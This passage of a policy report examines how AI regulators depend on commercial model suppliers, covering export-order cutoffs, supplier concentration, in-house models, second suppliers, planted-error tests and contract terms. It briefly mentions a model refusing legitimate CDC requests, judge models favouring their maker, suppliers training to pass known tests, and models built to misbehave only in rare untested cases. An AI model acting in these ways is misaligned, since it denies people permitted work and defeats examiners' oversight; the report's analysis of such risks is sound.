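A regulator anywhere in the world that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it for more than two weeks, with no time to prepare. It could still have used Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

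The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes mixed reactions among allied governments. An article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rejected the idea that the episode was a "kill switch" for Europe. But it conceded that the order excluded allied experts who protect critical infrastructure, because it sorted people by nationality rather than by how dangerous they were. An examiner who loses access before a deadline faces the same problem whether the cutoff was a security measure or a deliberate attempt to exert pressure.

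### How many suppliers examiners have

Examiners have few suppliers to choose from. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's 2026 survey, which included financial firms as well as regulators, 69% of respondents relied on OpenAI. Among the regulators alone, almost half used OpenAI's models.

Relying on OpenAI's models could cause trouble even if the company never withdrew one. Suppose a bank uses a model to detect money laundering, and its supervisor uses the same model to check the bank's work. The supervisor may then miss the same cases as the bank. An outage would also stop the bank's detection and the supervisor's checks at the same time.

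Danielsson's *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* recommends that financial authorities record which AI systems banks use and where the banks buy them. An authority could add its own suppliers to that record. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies, so a European regulator that bought from all three would still depend on US government decisions.

### The EU's wait for Mythos

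Developers and governments have even more control over models that are not on general sale. In April 2026, Anthropic unveiled Mythos as a model with unusually strong hacking abilities and gave it only to selected organisations. AISI had already tested early versions, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access.

That spring, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new model of its own, IAPP reported. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

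Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos after a meeting with the Commission on 29 May. The two sides still had to agree on security arrangements, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The US export order then interrupted the process. TNW's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the order cut ENISA off and that the EU had to negotiate with the White House. But ENISA probably did not have working access yet. An official had confirmed shortly before the order that it was not active, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

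By September, ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Techzine, ENISA is allowed to use Mythos only for defensive purposes and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA received. A model with extra safeguards may refuse tasks that the unrestricted version would perform, so examiners may learn little about one version by testing the other.

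The AI Office can demand access to Mythos to evaluate it, but this power does not let the office use the model to examine other systems. It is also unclear what a developer would do if the EU demanded access that a US export order prohibited.

### What each remedy can prevent

No single remedy deals with all of these harms:

| Remedy | Helps against | Does not prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
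| Open-weight model run in-house | Withdrawal by the supplier, exposure, unannounced changes, price rises | The model's own errors and biases | Computers, engineers and often a weaker model |
| Several suppliers | Loss of one supplier, price rises | An order that covers all of them | Testing each model; more companies may handle the files |
| A second judge from another developer | Kindness to the maker | Errors that both models share | A second run and more care with confidential files |
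| Planted errors | Unnoticed model changes, some kinds of favouritism | Loss of the tool | Staff time to prepare the test |
| Independent upkeep of testing software | A developer changing or neglecting the software | Dependence on the models it uses | Money for maintenance |
| Exit terms in the contract | Price rises, sudden withdrawal by the supplier, loss of the examiner's own work | Government orders | Negotiation and perhaps a higher price |

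### Running a model in-house

An authority that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not have to send its files or questions to a supplier. The supplier cannot change or withdraw the authority's copy, though the authority's own government could still forbid its use.

Danielsson, who directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, thinks financial authorities need their own AI capabilities because they are in an "arms race" with the private sector. He thinks they are right to be reluctant to use commercial systems, especially from foreign suppliers, because confidential data might leak. But he suspects that most authorities would struggle to find the money and staff to match private systems, whether they built a model from scratch or adapted an open one.

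The hardware alone can be expensive. GLM-5.1, the open-weight model that Pour Demain ran in sealed hardware, has about 744 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs about 744 gigabytes of fast memory just to load. A server with eight 141-gigabyte AI chips has enough memory but typically costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The authority would also need engineers to keep the system secure and install better models as they appear. A smaller model would be cheaper but usually less capable.

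Whether the loss of capability matters depends partly on what the examiner is willing to send to a supplier. Suppose a strong hosted model finds 90% of the problems in the files it reads, and a weaker in-house model finds 80%. There are 1,000 problems, of which 300 are in files too sensitive to send out:

| Arrangement | Problems found |
|---|---|
| Hosted model only, without the sensitive files | 630 |
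| In-house model for everything | 800 |
| Hosted model for ordinary files, in-house model for sensitive ones | 870 |

With these error rates, the weaker model alone finds more problems than the hosted model once about 11% of the problems are in files the hosted model can't access. The FDA faced a similar choice in 2025, when its staff had a strong model that could not search the agency's files.

The risk of an interruption is a weaker reason to use the in-house model for everything. Suppose the examiner could send all its files to the hosted model, but lost access to it for 18 days a year and never caught up on the missed work. The hosted model would still find about 856 of the 1,000 problems, compared with 800 for the in-house model. Using the in-house model during the interruption would raise the total to about 895. For many agencies, then, an open-weight model may be more useful as a backup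 and for sensitive files than as a complete replacement.

These figures assume a moderate difference in ability. The loss could be much larger when an examiner uses a weak model to supervise a frontier model, because supervision failed more often in experiments when the supervised model was much stronger.

### Local suppliers and shared models

Danielsson proposes a compromise in which authorities work with suppliers in their own jurisdiction, which would give them more control. This could protect a European regulator from an American export order. It would not have helped the FDA, because Anthropic was already a local supplier. Many countries also have no local company with a model as good as the leading American ones.

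Authorities could also share the cost. Danielsson suggests federated learning, in which each authority trains a common model on its own data and shares only the resulting weights. He argues that it is practically impossible to recover individual records from those weights, but researchers have recovered training data both from finished models and from the updates that participants share. Authorities would therefore need additional protection before training such a model on confidential bank data. They could avoid much of this risk by sharing an ordinary open-weight model and the engineers who maintain it, but not their data.

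A customer can also run a closed model without giving its maker access. In the California case, neither side disputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or access, change or shut down a model once it was on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic could update the model only by supplying a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud companies tested first.

This arrangement offers much of the privacy and stability of an in-house model without the loss of capability. But the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, and a small regulator may not have the bargaining power to get the same terms.

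### Using more than one supplier

The FDA's change of model would have been more disruptive if Gemini had not already been available in Elsa. Keeping a second supplier ready is probably the cheapest protection against losing the first, because the examiner pays mainly for testing and occasional use. But the second model has to work with the examiner's prompts and documents, and one that nobody has used for a year may not.

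The best choice of second supplier depends on the risk. An agency worried about disputes between its government and one company can choose another company in the same country, but one worried about foreign export controls needs a supplier outside the country that imposes them, or a model it runs itself.

Using more suppliers can also increase the risk of leaks. Chew and Yang point out that companies keep prompts for different lengths of time, and that automated checks for misuse can create records about a user's questions even when the company does not store the text. A company that promises not to train on the data may still do either. They describe possible leaks, not known ones. An examiner can reduce the risk by testing the backup on old or invented files and sending it real ones only when necessary.

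A second supplier can also help when a model refuses legitimate requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the standard commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no evidence that the limits were malicious or negligent. Examiners who study biological or hacking risks could easily have the same problem, since their questions may resemble an attacker's. Another model might answer them while the first supplier adjusts its filters.

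### Examining a developer with its own model

An examiner should not rely only on Claude to judge Anthropic, or only on GPT to judge OpenAI. The model may be biased towards its maker or miss the same errors as the model under examination. Also, if the examiner sends its questions to the developer's servers, the developer might learn which incident or employee the examiner is interested in.

A second model from another company is cheap to run, but using it can expose one developer's secrets to a competitor. If the AI Office used an OpenAI service to read Anthropic's confidential files, Anthropic would have good reason to object, even if OpenAI promised not to look at them. An in-house model, or a closed model that its maker cannot access, is a better choice for such files. For public documents and ordinary test transcripts, two hosted models from different companies will often be enough.

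People can then check the cases where the models disagree and a random sample of the rest.

### Planting errors to test the tool

To check a tool without inspecting its weights, an examiner can hide known errors in copies of real files and count how many the tool finds. For example, staff might change the date of a safety test so that it falls after a model's release, or delete one failed result from a table. They should keep the altered copies separate from the real evidence.

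Suppose staff plant 100 errors and the tool finds 90. The tool's true detection rate for errors of this kind is probably between about 83% and 94%. If staff give the tool the same files every month, they can also notice when a supplier changes the model. If the tool misses 17 errors it used to find and finds only two it used to miss, its score falls to 75. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. LLM answers vary between runs, so staff should first repeat the test a few times to learn how much the score normally varies.

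The same method can reveal some kinds of favouritism. Staff can give the tool two copies of a report that differ only in the developer's name, and check whether it misses more errors when the report names the tool's own developer. This would reveal bias towards a company but not a preference for text that sounds familiar to the model, so staff should also plant errors in documents written by different models.

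Preparing the files takes expert time, but the examiner can reuse them with every new model. The examiner should keep the answers secret and replace some files regularly, because a supplier that knew the test could train its model to pass. Regular replacement also helps because running the test on the supplier's servers may reveal the files, even if nobody hands over the answers.

Planted errors are less useful against a supplier that deliberately hides a defect. The Pentagon eventually argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version of Claude before delivering it. Lin found no sound basis for this fear and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but the appeals court majority considered the fear reasonable. A test cannot settle the question, because someone could design a model to misbehave only in a rare situation that the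 examiner didn't think to test.

### Who maintains the testing software

Examiners can also depend on suppliers for the software around a model. Anthropic created the testing tool Petri, and its own model scored best overall in the tool's first trial. A competitor or regulator might reasonably want someone else to control the scoring, even though there is no evidence that Anthropic designed the test to favour itself.

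With the third version, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation. Anthropic said the transfer would help keep Petri independent of any AI developer, so that people would see its results as neutral and credible. Because Petri is open source, AISI could continue with its own copy without a new licence if Meridian Labs stopped maintaining it or made changes AISI disliked, though this would take programmers' time.

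Even after the transfer, a Petri test is not fully independent. It still needs auditor and judge models, and if these run on a developer's servers, the developer or its government can withdraw them. The new version has an add-on called Dish, which makes tests more realistic by using the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use. An outside evaluator may need the developer's help to get these, which can create a new form of dependence. An examiner with legal powers could demand them, but AISI would usually have to ask the developer for them.

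Maintaining the software independently also requires steady funding. If most of the money came from the companies whose models the software tests, moving the software to a nonprofit would remove only part of the conflict of interest. Several governments could share the cost, since they would all use the same code.

### What a contract can secure

An examiner has the most bargaining power before it adapts its work to a supplier's tool. Suppose switching would later cost an agency $600,000 and the next contract lasts three years. The supplier could raise its price by almost $200,000 a year, and staying would still be cheaper for the agency than leaving.

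A contract could limit such increases and require notice before the supplier changes or retires a model. It could also give the examiner time to test the new version while the old one keeps running, and set how long the supplier may keep prompts before deleting them. These terms cost relatively little to write, though a supplier may charge more for keeping an old model available.

Contract terms bind the supplier but can't overrule a government, so they would not have prevented the interruptions of 2026. The President's order gave some agencies six months to comply, but HHS ended its staff's direct access to Claude within three days. In June, Anthropic disabled its models on the day it received the export order.

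A contract can still ensure that the examiner keeps its own work, including its prompts, labelled cases, planted errors and past results, in a form that other software can read. The examiner should also record which model and version produced each analysis, so it can explain an inconsistency later and redo the affected work. Some prompts will need rewriting for a new model, but the examiner can test a replacement from any supplier on its old cases, because their correct answers will not change.
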